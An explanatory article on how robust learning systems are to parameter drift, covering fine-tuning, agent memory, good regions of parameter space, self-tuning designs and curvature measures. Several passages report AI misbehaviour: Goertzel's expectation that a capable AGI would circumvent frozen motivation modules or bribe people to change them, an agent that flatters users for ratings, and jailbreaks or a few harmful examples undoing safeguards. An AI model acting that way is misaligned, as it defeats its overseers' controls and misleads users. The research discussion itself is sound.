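# Robustness of learning systems to parameter drift: do large, connected regions of good behaviour exist?

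## Parameters, behaviour and drift

A learning system's parameters are the adjustable numbers that affect what it does. Large language models, the neural networks behind present-day chatbots, have billions of them. Parameter drift is the gradual movement of these numbers over many updates, and a system is robust to drift if it keeps behaving well as they move. How robust it can be depends on which parameter values give good behaviour, and on whether those values stay good as the system learns more.

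### Weights and fine-tuning

Most of a language model's parameters are weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it, training the same weights further on a new, much smaller dataset so that the model, for example, follows instructions or refuses harmful requests.

Fine-tuning of this kind tends to change the weights only slightly. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared seven released pairs of base and instruction-following models and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the two sets of weights in each pair (1 would mean that they point in exactly the same direction). A small change can still be enough to alter behaviour. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment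 in which ten harmful training examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and of a LLaMA-2 chat model. The direction of the change also matters. In one of Altaf's tests, a random update of the same size as the real one cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60% to 5%.

Counts of how many weights changed during fine-tuning can mislead, because rounding can erase small updates. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that at least 68.5% of weights did not change when developers fine-tuned models by rewarding good outputs. Those models kept their weights in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant bits, so an update smaller than half a rounding step left a weight unchanged. In Altaf's first runs, on other kinds of fine-tuning, this rounding alone left 77–98% of the weights unchanged. Rounding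 may therefore account for some of the unchanged weights in the 2025 paper.

### Loss, gradient descent and the learning rate

A model with two weights fits on a sheet of paper. Suppose that it multiplies its input x first by w₁ and then by w₂, so that its output is w₁w₂x, and that its training data hold one example: for the input 1, the right output is 1. The loss is a number that measures how badly a system does on given data, with lower values better. Here it can be the squared error:

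L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

If we plot w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, each point on the plane is one choice of values for both, and the plane is the model's parameter space. A language model's parameter space works the same way, with billions of axes.

Training by gradient descent starts at some point, works out how steeply the loss rises in the direction of each weight, and takes a step the opposite way:

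θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

θ is the list of parameters being trained, ∇L is the gradient (the slopes of the loss), and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. At the point (2, 1), the output is 2, the loss is 1 and the gradient is (2, 4). With η = 0.1, one step leads to (1.8, 0.6), where the output is 1.08 and the loss is 0.0064. A few more steps reduce the error to almost zero.

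With η = 0.5, training from the same start fails. The first step lands on (1, −1) and the second on (−1, 1), both with a loss of 4, and the third returns to (1, −1). The model alternates between these two points forever and never learns its one example.

The learning rate is a control setting, a parameter that affects how a system learns or reasons (usually called a "hyperparameter" in machine learning). It determines whether the weights ever reach values that work, though it does not appear in the formula for the output. From here on, θ includes both weights and control settings.

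### The knowledge store

Some systems learn without changing their weights. One example is ExpRAG, a very simple agent that Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) built in *Evo-Memory*. An agent is a language model that works through tasks using tools and a memory. For each new task, ExpRAG searches its memory for the k most similar past tasks, where k is a control setting, and gives the language model these tasks along with the new one. After the model answers, ExpRAG stores the task, the answer and whether the answer was right as a new entry in its memory.

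The growing memory changes what the agent does, even though the model's weights stay the same. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the average score over a group of question-answering and tool-use tests was 0.54 without memory and 0.59 with ExpRAG. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.70. Other memory designs lowered performance, including one that stores reusable workflows, which reduced the average to 0.48.

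A system's knowledge store is what it has learned or recorded. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) represent it as a state that changes over time and may be a text buffer, a vector database (which finds entries by similarity of meaning), a graph or some mixture. The agent forms new entries, merges or discards old ones, and retrieves those it needs for a task. Other parameters may change while the language model's weights stay fixed. For example, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes Memento, an agent that trains only its policy for picking past cases from memory.

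Knowledge can also be stored in the weights, which Hu and colleagues classify as parametric memory. Recording a fact this way changes the parameters, so the memory store and the parameters are not clearly separate.

### The good region

Let K(t) be the knowledge store at time t, B a score for behaviour, with higher values better, and b a threshold. The good region at time t is the set

G(t) = {θ : B(θ, K(t)) ≥ b}

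The region of good behaviour contains every choice of parameters with which the system, given its knowledge K(t) at time t, scores at least b. If the system stores its knowledge in its weights, K(t) has to mean the facts and tasks it has learned so far, and B measures how well the system performs on them.

For the two-weight model, let a be the right output for the input 1 according to present knowledge, and let B = 1 − |w₁w₂ − a|. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, the good region consists of all points where w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. These points form two thin curved strips, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

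How much drift a system can tolerate depends on the room around its current parameters, not on the total size of the region. Each strip is infinitely long and has infinite area, but the room around a given point may be tiny. At (1, 1), with w₁ held fixed, w₂ can change by 0.1 in either direction before the model leaves the region. At (10, 0.1), it can change by only 0.01.

A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. The two strips are not connected to each other, because every path between them crosses an axis, where the output and B are both 0. Connectedness, like size, depends on the threshold. If the threshold is lowered to b = 0, the strips merge into one region through the origin.

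The region can also move while the parameters stay fixed, so its size and connectedness at one moment do not determine whether a model will keep performing well. If new data raise a from 1 to 1.1, the strips shift to products between 1.0 and 1.2 and still overlap the old ones. If a jumps to 2, the new strips cover products between 1.9 and 2.1 and do not overlap the old ones, so a model at (1, 1) fails even though its weights have not changed.

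The Rashomon set in machine learning is closely related to G(t). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as all models whose loss exceeds that of a reference model by no more than ε. A larger ε leaves more models to choose from but allows a greater sacrifice in accuracy. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, use a version with several metrics, each with its own threshold. They note that finding the whole set is computationally infeasible. Researchers usually train many models from random starting points and keep those that qualify, which yields scattered points in the set but no information about paths between them.

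The closest published match for language models is the definition of a safety basin in *AsFT* (2025). *AsFT* moves a trained model's weights along two random directions within set limits and counts the positions where a measure of unsafe behaviour stays below a threshold. This describes part of the good region around one model, on a two-dimensional slice through a space of billions of dimensions. Neither this definition nor the Rashomon set includes a term for growing knowledge.

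Peng and colleagues added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models, and their results show how much the choice of score matters. Safety, measured by refusals of harmful requests, stayed level for some distance from the original weights and then dropped abruptly. General capability was highest at the original weights and declined gradually from there. The same changes to the same weights therefore give a region with a sharp edge under the safety score, while under the capability score the edge depends on the choice of b. The scoring method can also mislead. Their test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain keywords, which inflated the safety score of an untuned base model that repeated the safety instructions in its prompt.

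Heilmann and colleagues study models that many separate clients, such as hospitals or banks, train together without pooling their data. Such a model can meet the threshold on average over all clients but miss it for one of them. Calling a good region large therefore means little unless one specifies the score, the threshold and for whom the model must meet it.

### Where drift comes from

Some drift is accidental. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they sometimes computed wrong results without an error message. They trained identical models side by side on a faulty and a healthy machine. When they reset the weights to match after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. When they let the errors build up, the training loss stayed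 nearly identical on both machines while the weights moved steadily apart.

On one machine, the weights showed no drift for 450 steps and then separated quickly. Most of the models drifted from their twins at similar rates, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers infer that an error pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the weights apart. They also fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on question answering. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the healthy one, and disagreed with it no more than a change in the order of the training data would have caused. However, a spike in the loss near the end of one run left that model with zero accuracy on a reading test where the healthy model scored 90.79%. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a later work on lasting hardware faults, likewise found that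 a model can be damaged even when its loss looks normal.

Learning from new data changes parameters deliberately, but any effect on old tasks is unintended. Neuroscientists use a narrower term, representational drift. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) define it as lasting change in a network's internal responses to a task while performance on that task stays the same, excluding fluctuation that keeps returning to its starting value. The two-weight model can also drift in this way. When its weights move from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), the inner signal w₁x doubles but the output does not change. Parameter drift is broader and includes changes that lead to forgetting.

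Learning methods differ in how much they let weights change. As *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) explains, elastic weight consolidation keeps the weights that mattered for earlier tasks close to their earlier values, whereas experience replay mixes stored examples of those tasks into the new training and leaves all weights free to change.

For a classifier, *STABLE* (2026) gives a simple bound on the harm that a move can do. The margin of an example is the score of the right class minus the score of its strongest rival. Suppose that, near the old parameters θ*, no class score changes by more than C times the distance moved. The right score can then fall by at most C‖θ − θ*‖ and a rival's can rise by at most as much, so the margin shrinks by at most

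2C‖θ − θ*‖

With a margin of 0.6 and C = 1, the answer cannot change until the parameters have moved by 0.3. The weakness of this bound is that C must be estimated and is valid only in the neighbourhood where the assumption holds.

A self-modifying system also chooses some of its own changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, list prompts, code, retrieval memories, hyperparameters and update rules among the things that current agents revise. Self-adapting language models, which write their own fine-tuning data, are another example of self-modification. In Wang and colleagues' formal model, the system makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its own utility. They distinguish utility, which may depend on test scores, speed or other proxies, from the system's error on new data, so an edit can raise utility while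 also increasing that error.

They also classify control settings by what changing them does. A new learning rate alters how the system searches among the functions it can already compute, while a new retrieval size, such as k in ExpRAG, alters which functions it can compute. Some edits also enlarge the parameter space. In one of their examples, a learner that fits polynomials keeps raising the degree, which adds a weight each time. The old good region remains in the new space, with the extra weight equal to zero, but the system can now drift in a new direction as that weight changes.

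### Changed parameters and changed inputs

Much of the literature on robust neural networks concerns altered inputs, such as a noisy image or a misleading prompt, with the parameters fixed. For example, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box and estimate how large its error may become when its inputs are noisy. They can do so because a network's sensitivity to its inputs depends only on the function it computes, whichever weights implement it. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) makes this point for networks with feedback connections.

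A model's sensitivity to parameter changes depends on its weights, not only on the function it computes. The two-weight model computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), so no test on inputs alone can distinguish the two settings. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in both cases. But if the input stays at 1, adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output to 1.1 at the first setting and to 2 at the second.

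Training methods that harden a network against bad inputs do not carry over easily to weight changes either. In these methods, developers look for the worst input and then adjust the weights to cope with it. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) points out that when the disturbance is a change to the weights themselves, both steps act on the weights, so the method is no longer straightforward.

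A real model can be robust to small changes in its weights without being robust to changes in its prompts. The chat models that Peng and colleagues studied kept refusing plain harmful requests under small random changes to their weights, but specially built "jailbreak" prompts got past their safeguards. Slight changes to the weights made many of those prompts fail. The researchers suggest altering the weights before each answer as a crude defence, but add that an attacker could search for prompts that work on several altered copies at once.

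## Why a system that tunes itself would need large, connected good regions

A self-tuning system measures its own performance and adjusts its parameters in response. The argument that it needs large, connected good regions has four premises:

1. The right parameter values depend on what is in the knowledge store.
2. The knowledge store keeps changing.
3. Tuning is imprecise: it brings the parameters close to the best values, but not exactly to them.
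4. Tuning is local: each adjustment moves the parameters only a short distance.

If all four conditions hold, the good region must be wide enough to absorb tuning errors, overlap with the good region a moment later, and contain a path from the current parameters to later ones.

### The premises in practice

The right value of a control setting can depend on how much a system has stored. In the memory agent ExpRAG, a retrieval size of k = 20 returns every past task, relevant or not, when the memory holds 20 tasks, but only the closest matches when it holds 50,000. Engineers have long faced the same problem with machines. Peek's *Parameter Learning for Performance Adaptation in Large Space Structures* describes a learning system that picks new settings for the controller of a flexible space structure. Changing the settings widened the range of conditions in which the controller could operate,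 which suggests that no single group of settings worked for all of them.

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) designed AERA, a control architecture that adds and deletes its own components as it runs. They assume that its surroundings never stop changing, so it must also re-learn skills that no longer fit them.

Tuning is imprecise because a system can only estimate how good a setting is. If it answers 80% of questions correctly, a test of 100 questions measures this with a standard error of four percentage points, so the system cannot reliably tell apart two settings that differ by one or two points. Tuning is also local when the system uses a method such as gradient descent, which cannot detect a better region on the far side of a bad one.

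The system needs a path through time as well as parameter space. Its parameters θ(t) must lie in the good region G(t) at every moment t, so only the part of the region it occupies has to persist as the region changes. The two-weight model from the previous section has two separate good strips when the right output a is 1, but a model at (1, 1) never has to move to the other strip. If a falls slowly from 1 to −1, the model can stay in the good region by holding w₁ at 1 and lowering w₂ with a.

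A path of good settings can also end. Suppose that a control setting works well near 0.3 and near 0.7 but not in between, and that the good range near 0.3 shrinks as the memory grows and eventually disappears. A system that started near 0.3 and made only small adjustments could not then reach the good settings near 0.7 without passing through bad ones.

### A moving range

Suppose that a control setting works as long as it is within a distance r of some centre, and that the centre moves by v per step as knowledge grows. Tuning places the setting within e of the centre. In the worst case the setting lands behind the centre, which then moves further away from it. After n steps the distance is e + vn, so the system must re-tune after at most

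N = (r − e)/v

steps. With a half-width r of 0.1, a movement v of 0.002 and a tuning error e of 0.02, N is 40. With a half-width of 0.05, it is 15. Halving the width cuts the interval by more than half, because the tuning error uses up the same amount of room in both cases. With a half-width of less than 0.02, no re-tuning schedule can guarantee good behaviour.

A delay between measuring the centre and changing the setting increases the error. If the delay is ten steps, the centre moves another 0.02 before the change takes effect, and the error can reach 0.04. But if the direction of drift is known, the system can choose a setting ahead of the centre and let the centre move past it, which doubles the interval.

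| Half-width | Aims at the centre | Aims at the centre, ten-step delay | Aims ahead, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 30 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.05 | 15 steps | 5 steps | 30 steps |

With the narrower range and the delay, each tuning is good for only five steps but takes ten to produce. A system that finishes one tuning before it starts the next could therefore spend half its time outside the range.

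The good ranges must also overlap. The centre moves by 0.2 in 100 steps, which is the full width of the wider range, so no setting can stay good for more than 100 steps.

With many parameters, the shape of the good region matters too. If 25 parameters each have an independent error of about 0.02, their combined distance from the centre is typically 0.02 × √25 = 0.1. If the good region is a ball of radius 0.1, that is enough to reach its edge. If each parameter can instead vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, regardless of the others, the errors do not add up, and each is only about a fifth of its limit.

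### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a self-tuning machine, the homeostat, in the 1940s and described it in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in all the others. Ashby treated the positions of the magnets as essential variables, the quantities that an organism must keep within bounds to survive, such as body temperature. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, changing the strength of the unit's connections. The switching went on until all the magnets stayed within bounds. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Ordinary feedback corrects small disturbances, and a slower process changes the parameters when that feedback fails.

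The homeostat needed good combinations of switch positions to be common. It did not need a connected region or much precision, because it jumped between combinations, out of 25⁴ = 390,625, and tolerated bad behaviour while it searched. If a random combination works with probability f, a random search takes 1/f attempts on average. This is quick when f is 1/10, but the number of attempts grows very fast with the number of parts. If 20 switches each have an even chance of being right, the search takes about a million attempts when the machine can only test whether all of them are right at once, but about 40 when it can test each switch separately. Ashby later studied "multistable" systems, in which many ultrastable parts are loosely joined and can adapt more or less separately.

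Ashby also worked on small parameter changes, as an index to his journal, ashby.info's *Parameter*, records. In 1941 he derived how far a system's resting point moves when several parameters change a little, and found that the shift is a linear function of the changes. In modern notation, if the state x changes at the rate f(x, p), where p stands for the parameters, then the resting point x* shifts by

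Δx* ≈ −(∂f/∂x)⁻¹ (∂f/∂p) Δp

For example, if x changes at the rate p − kx, it comes to rest at p/k, and an error of 0.01 in p moves the resting point by 0.01/k. With k = 1 the shift is 0.01, but with k = 0.01 it is 1, so an error that is harmless when the system returns strongly to rest can be serious when it returns weakly. In another entry from that year, Ashby wrote that a higher level must usually change more slowly than a lower one, so that the lower level has time to settle. In a self-tuning system, a new setting therefore needs time to show its effect before the system evaluates it. Engineers working on adaptive control have since studied such speed limits in detail.

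### CogPrime

CogPrime is a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. It stores knowledge in a network of "Atoms", each with numbers for how true and how important it is. Separate processes for reasoning, program learning and directing attention all work on this network. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) hypothesises that intelligence depends on structures and dynamics that emerge across the whole knowledge base, and calls it "tricky" to make them emerge from a combination of different algorithms.

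According to Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, the store is also meant to change often, as the system creates and deletes Atoms in patterns that may vary a great deal over time. They expected a highly intelligent version to need billions of Atoms. They had run systems with hundreds of millions, but only a couple of very simple processes acted on most of those Atoms.

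If useful behaviour emerges only from the whole system, developers cannot choose control settings, such as how fast attention spreads or when to delete an Atom, by looking at one process at a time. Settings that work with a small store may also fail with a larger one. This is an inference from the design and would need to be tested by experiment. CogPrime, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) renames PrimeAGI, was only partly implemented, so it is an example of a system to which the argument would apply, not evidence that good regions are wide or narrow.

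Goertzel expects related pieces of knowledge in the design to restore each other, which could make the good regions wider. In his example, an agent that builds towers from blocks partly forgets how to build the base, but can work it out again from what it knows about the middle, which the base must support. A setting that deletes slightly too many Atoms would then do less harm, provided that enough related knowledge remained.

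Richard Loosemore raised a more basic objection to self-tuning AGI designs in a mailing-list discussion. He argued that if intelligence is complex in the way he suspected, parameter tuning "will never be good enough", and a system might need a complete redesign of its architecture. In the terms used here, G(t) might be empty, meaning that no choice of parameters gives good behaviour. The four premises do not rule this out. The argument shows only what a good region would have to be like for self-tuning to work, if one exists.

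### Goertzel's conditions on goal change

Goertzel later took up the related problem of how an AGI can keep rewriting itself without changing its goals too quickly. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes "metagoals", which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. Some aim to keep the top-level goals the same, and others let them change at a moderate pace.

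Goertzel represents the system as a probability distribution over its possible states, and a function F turns each distribution into the next as the system develops. A fixed point is a distribution x for which F(x) = x. At a fixed point the system can still move from state to state, but the probabilities of those states no longer change. His metagoals push the system towards a fixed point at which its goals are stable or change only moderately.

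For stable goals he relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose that F always brings two points closer together, so that for some number c below 1

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

where d is the distance between them. Then there is exactly one fixed point, and applying F again and again leads to it from any starting point. The same idea applies to the moving range. If a tuner removes half of its error at every step (c = 0.5), makes a new error of up to e and tracks a centre that moves by v, its distance from the centre eventually stays below

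(e + v)/(1 − c) = (0.02 + 0.002)/0.5 = 0.044

which fits even in the range of half-width 0.05. If it removes only a tenth of its error at every step (c = 0.9), the bound is 0.22, more than twice the half-width of the wider range. A contraction can therefore keep a system near its target despite errors, but only if it is strong enough for the size of the errors and the width of the region.

For goals that change gradually, Goertzel uses either this theorem or Schauder's, which requires less of F. Under Schauder's theorem, F has a fixed point if it is continuous and maps a convex, compact set into itself. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In an ordinary space of finitely many dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. Without all three conditions, F may have no fixed point. Rotating a ring by a quarter turn moves every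 point, which is possible because a ring is not convex. Adding 1 to every number changes them all, which is possible because the number line is not compact. Continuity rules out sudden jumps that skip over a fixed point.

These conditions apply to distributions over system states and do not show that good regions in parameter space are connected. The set of distributions is convex, because a mixture of two distributions is also a distribution, but good regions in parameter space often are not. In the two-weight model, the good strip is connected but not convex. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both lie in it, but at the point halfway between them, (5.5, 0.55), the output is about 3 instead of 1.

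Schauder's theorem also doesn't show how to find the fixed point or whether it is desirable. Goertzel therefore turns to approximate versions, which find a point that F moves by less than some small amount ε. Such a point may still be far from any true fixed point. He describes his treatment as semi-formal, with sketched proofs.

### Jumping between saved copies

A system that tunes itself might not need its good regions to be connected, because it could save several versions of itself, test them and switch to whichever works best. The parameters between two versions could give terrible results, but the system would never use them. The homeostat also jumped from one set of parameters to another, as does a developer who trains a new model from scratch and then replaces the old one.

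Jumping does not remove the need for width and overlap, however. A saved copy passed its tests with the knowledge store of that time. In the moving-range example, a copy from more than 100 steps ago is certain to fail, because the good range has moved past it entirely. Going back to the old knowledge store as well would solve this, but the system would then lose whatever it had learned since. (Rolling back a bad change soon after making it costs much less.)

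Testing new candidates on the system's present knowledge instead takes time. Showing with 95% confidence that a candidate fails on fewer than 1% of tasks requires about 300 tests in a row without a failure. If each test takes one step and the tests run one after another, the range moves away before they finish. Running the tests in parallel, a wider range or slower movement would each help.

The system must also find candidates. A connected region makes this easier, because a small change to a working version is more likely to give another working version than a random choice of parameters is. Connectedness therefore still helps the search, but the system also still needs width and slow movement.

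### Freezing the parameters

A system could also stop tuning itself and learn only by adding to its memory. ExpRAG improved this way with fixed weights, so some learning does not require self-tuning. Freezing the weights removes tuning errors and the need for a path between good settings.

Freezing a setting can require a wider good region than re-tuning it, because a frozen setting has to stay within the region however far the region moves. In the worked example, a setting frozen at the centre lasts 50 steps, whereas a system that re-tunes every 40 steps can stay good indefinitely. Freezing works in the long run if the total movement is small. For example, if the centre moves by 0.002 in the first step and 5% less in each later step, it never moves more than 0.04 in total, and a setting frozen at the centre stays good forever.

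Designers could also freeze only the most important parts. Nivel and colleagues do this in AERA, where the system never rewrites the part that manages its motivations, since doing so could let it break the limits its designers set. Goertzel thinks this will not work for AGI at or above human level. He expects the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, and suggests the system might also persuade or bribe people to change the fixed parts.

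Neither side has much evidence. Nivel and colleagues built a prototype that learned to hold a spoken and visual dialogue by observing people, but this did not test whether frozen motivations can restrain a very capable system. Goertzel gives informal reasons and calls his view a "strong feeling". His objection is also weaker when the frozen part is an ordinary control setting, such as a retrieval size, that no part of the system would benefit from working around.

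### Stable bad behaviour

A wide region protects any behaviour it contains, good or bad, from small parameter changes, whether those changes are errors or corrections. If an agent has learned to win high ratings by flattering its users, and many nearby parameter values produce the same flattery, small corrections will not remove it.

Self-stabilising robots have a related problem. Zarco and Froese (2018), in *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, discuss legged robots whose neural controllers change their own connections whenever internal activity leaves a set range. The changes stop once activity returns to that range, but the robot may not have recovered the behaviour its designers wanted, because there are usually several ways to keep activity in range. They also note that the mechanism acts only after something has gone wrong. Ashby similarly remarked in his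 journal that brain activity sometimes leads an animal to its death with great ingenuity.

Zarco and Froese try the reverse approach. They repeatedly push a simulated network out of its stable state, let it settle again, and strengthen the connections between neurons that are active together in the new state. One stable state gradually dominates, and on average it satisfies more of the constraints that the original connections impose. The simulated network had no body or environment, though, so the result does not show that the dominant state would also produce useful behaviour in a robot.

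The best reply is that width is only a necessary condition. None of the four premises implies that a wide region is good, which depends on the score B that defines it. If B measures user ratings, the flattering agent is well inside the "good" region. The conclusion holds only if B captures the behaviour people want. Designers also have reason to make harmful behaviour easy to dislodge.

### Insensitivity and learning

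A system whose behaviour did not depend on its parameters would be perfectly robust to changes in them, but it could not learn by changing them. Ashby made the general point in his journal, noting in 1943 that someone who controls r parameters of a system can force r of its variables to behave as desired. By 1952 he was relating such control to the rank of the Jacobian, a table of how much each aspect of behaviour changes when each parameter changes slightly. The rank is the number of independent ways in which the parameters can change behaviour, so if it is zero they cannot change behaviour at all.

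However, a system can be sensitive in some directions and insensitive in others. In the two-weight model at (1, 1), raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 only changes the output from 1 to 0.99, while raising both by 0.1 changes it to 1.21. The weights can therefore drift a little in the first direction without harm, and the model can still learn a new correct output by moving them in the second.

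Different tasks can also depend on different parameters. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in all its old tasks. Changing w₂ has no effect on the old tasks, but it lets the model learn new tasks in which x₂ is not zero.

A system with n parameters and m measured aspects of behaviour, where m is smaller than n, has at least n − m independent directions in which a very small step leaves all m measurements practically unchanged. Language models have billions of parameters, but they also have to answer a huge variety of prompts well, so this count does not guarantee them much room. Noise and tuning errors also move the parameters in directions that do change behaviour. Good regions therefore need to be wide enough only in the directions that errors take, while the parameters must still affect behaviour in the directions that learning uses. Where these directions are the same,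 more protection from drift means slower learning.

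## How sensitivity to parameters is measured

A good region can be much wider in one direction than in another. Researchers measure its width either by calculating how the loss curves around the current parameters or by changing the parameters and recording the effect on the loss or test scores. Many of these measures come from work on generalisation, the ability of a trained network to do well on data it has never seen. Some of them predict how much drift a system can tolerate better than others do.

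### The gradient and the Hessian

Training computes the gradient at every step, so it costs nothing extra. At a minimum, however, all the slopes are zero, whether the valley is wide or narrow. What differs is how quickly the slopes grow as the parameters move away. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records this. For a small move δ from a minimum θ*,

L(θ* + δ) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

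In the two-weight model, L = (w₁w₂ − 1)². Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian has diagonal entries 2w₂² and 2w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 2. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in two perpendicular directions, 0 along the good strip and 2(w₁² + w₂²) across it. The curvature across the strip is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The model computes the same function at both points, but moving 0.1 across the strip raises the loss by about 0.02 at the first and about 1 at the second.

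The largest eigenvalue, often called the sharpness, gives the worst case for small moves. It also limits the learning rate η, because gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if η is less than 2 divided by this eigenvalue. The limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) but 0.01 at (10, 0.1), so the rate of 0.1 that worked earlier from (2, 1) would drive the model away from the minimum at (10, 0.1).

The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, describes the average case instead. If every weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the loss rises on average by about ½σ² times the trace. Suppose one network with 100 weights has curvature 1 in every direction, and another has curvature 100 in one direction and 0 in the rest. Both have a trace of 100, so random noise raises their loss by about the same amount on average, but the curvature in the worst direction is 100 times as large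 in the second network.

A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Software can find the largest eigenvalue without storing the matrix, by multiplying it by a series of vectors. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that this can take hundreds of rounds and may not converge, and that the fast code used to train language models often lacks the second derivatives the method needs. Most earlier studies therefore used networks with about ten million weights.

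Critical sharpness, a measure from Kalra and colleagues that takes less computation than the largest eigenvalue, is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. In the two-weight model at (2, 1), a gradient step raises the loss once η exceeds 0.25, so the critical sharpness is 8, while the largest eigenvalue is about 11.7. Finding η_c takes five or six forward passes, in which the model only computes its outputs, and Kalra and colleagues applied the method to models with up to seven billion weights. Critical sharpness covers only the direction of the current update, and the loss may curve more sharply in other directions.

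That direction can be the relevant one for drift. Kalra and colleagues also measured how far a fine-tuning update could go before the loss on the original training data rose. Going past that limit improved scores on the mathematics test GSM8K, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were better when fine-tuning stayed within it.

All these curvature measures describe the loss, which is often only a stand-in for the behaviour score B. If B counts correct answers, a tiny weight change usually leaves it unchanged, and a slightly larger one makes it jump. Its derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere and do not show how close the next jump is. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a score based on the probabilities of answers changed smoothly as a model's weights were moved, while counts of successful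 answers stayed level and then collapsed.

### Fisher information

The Fisher information measures how much the model's output distribution changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. If p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to output y for input x, the Fisher matrix is

F = E[∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ]

where the average runs over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model itself. For a small move δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, is about ½ δᵀFδ.

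Suppose the two-weight model predicts a normal distribution with mean w₁w₂x and variance 1. For the input x = 1, the larger eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). F is half the Hessian at these points, so both matrices give the same ranking.

Computing F requires inputs but no correct answers, which is convenient for a system that is regularly given new tasks. But correcting a mistake and making a new one can count as equally large changes.

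The full matrix is as big as the Hessian, so a common shortcut is to keep only the matrix's diagonal, which has one number per weight. This ignores how weights compensate for each other. At (1, 1), the diagonal predicts that raising both weights by 0.1 has the same effect as raising one and lowering the other by 0.1, but raising both changes the output far more.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) disputes the idea that flat minima explain why networks generalise. It studies networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights coming out by α doesn't change the function the network computes. Moving the two-weight model from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is this operation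 with α = 10.

They proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be made arbitrarily sharp in this way, whether sharpness is measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace. The same is true when sharpness is measured by the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. In the two-weight model, a circle of radius 0.1 around (10, 0.1) includes (10, 0), where the output is zero and the loss is 1. The highest loss in a circle of that size around (1, 1) is about 0.02. The two versions generalise equally well despite this difference in sharpness, because they give the same answer to every new input.

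The objection is weaker when sharpness is used to measure tolerance to drift, because drift acts on the weights the system actually has. If noise adds about 0.1 to each weight, the output of the model at (10, 0.1) does change more. But if errors are proportional to the size of each weight, the two versions are equally robust, since raising either weight by 1% raises the output by 1% at both points. Rounding errors are roughly proportional to weight size. Changes from training with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, are closer to noise of the same size on every weight, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size and so gives all weights steps of similar length.

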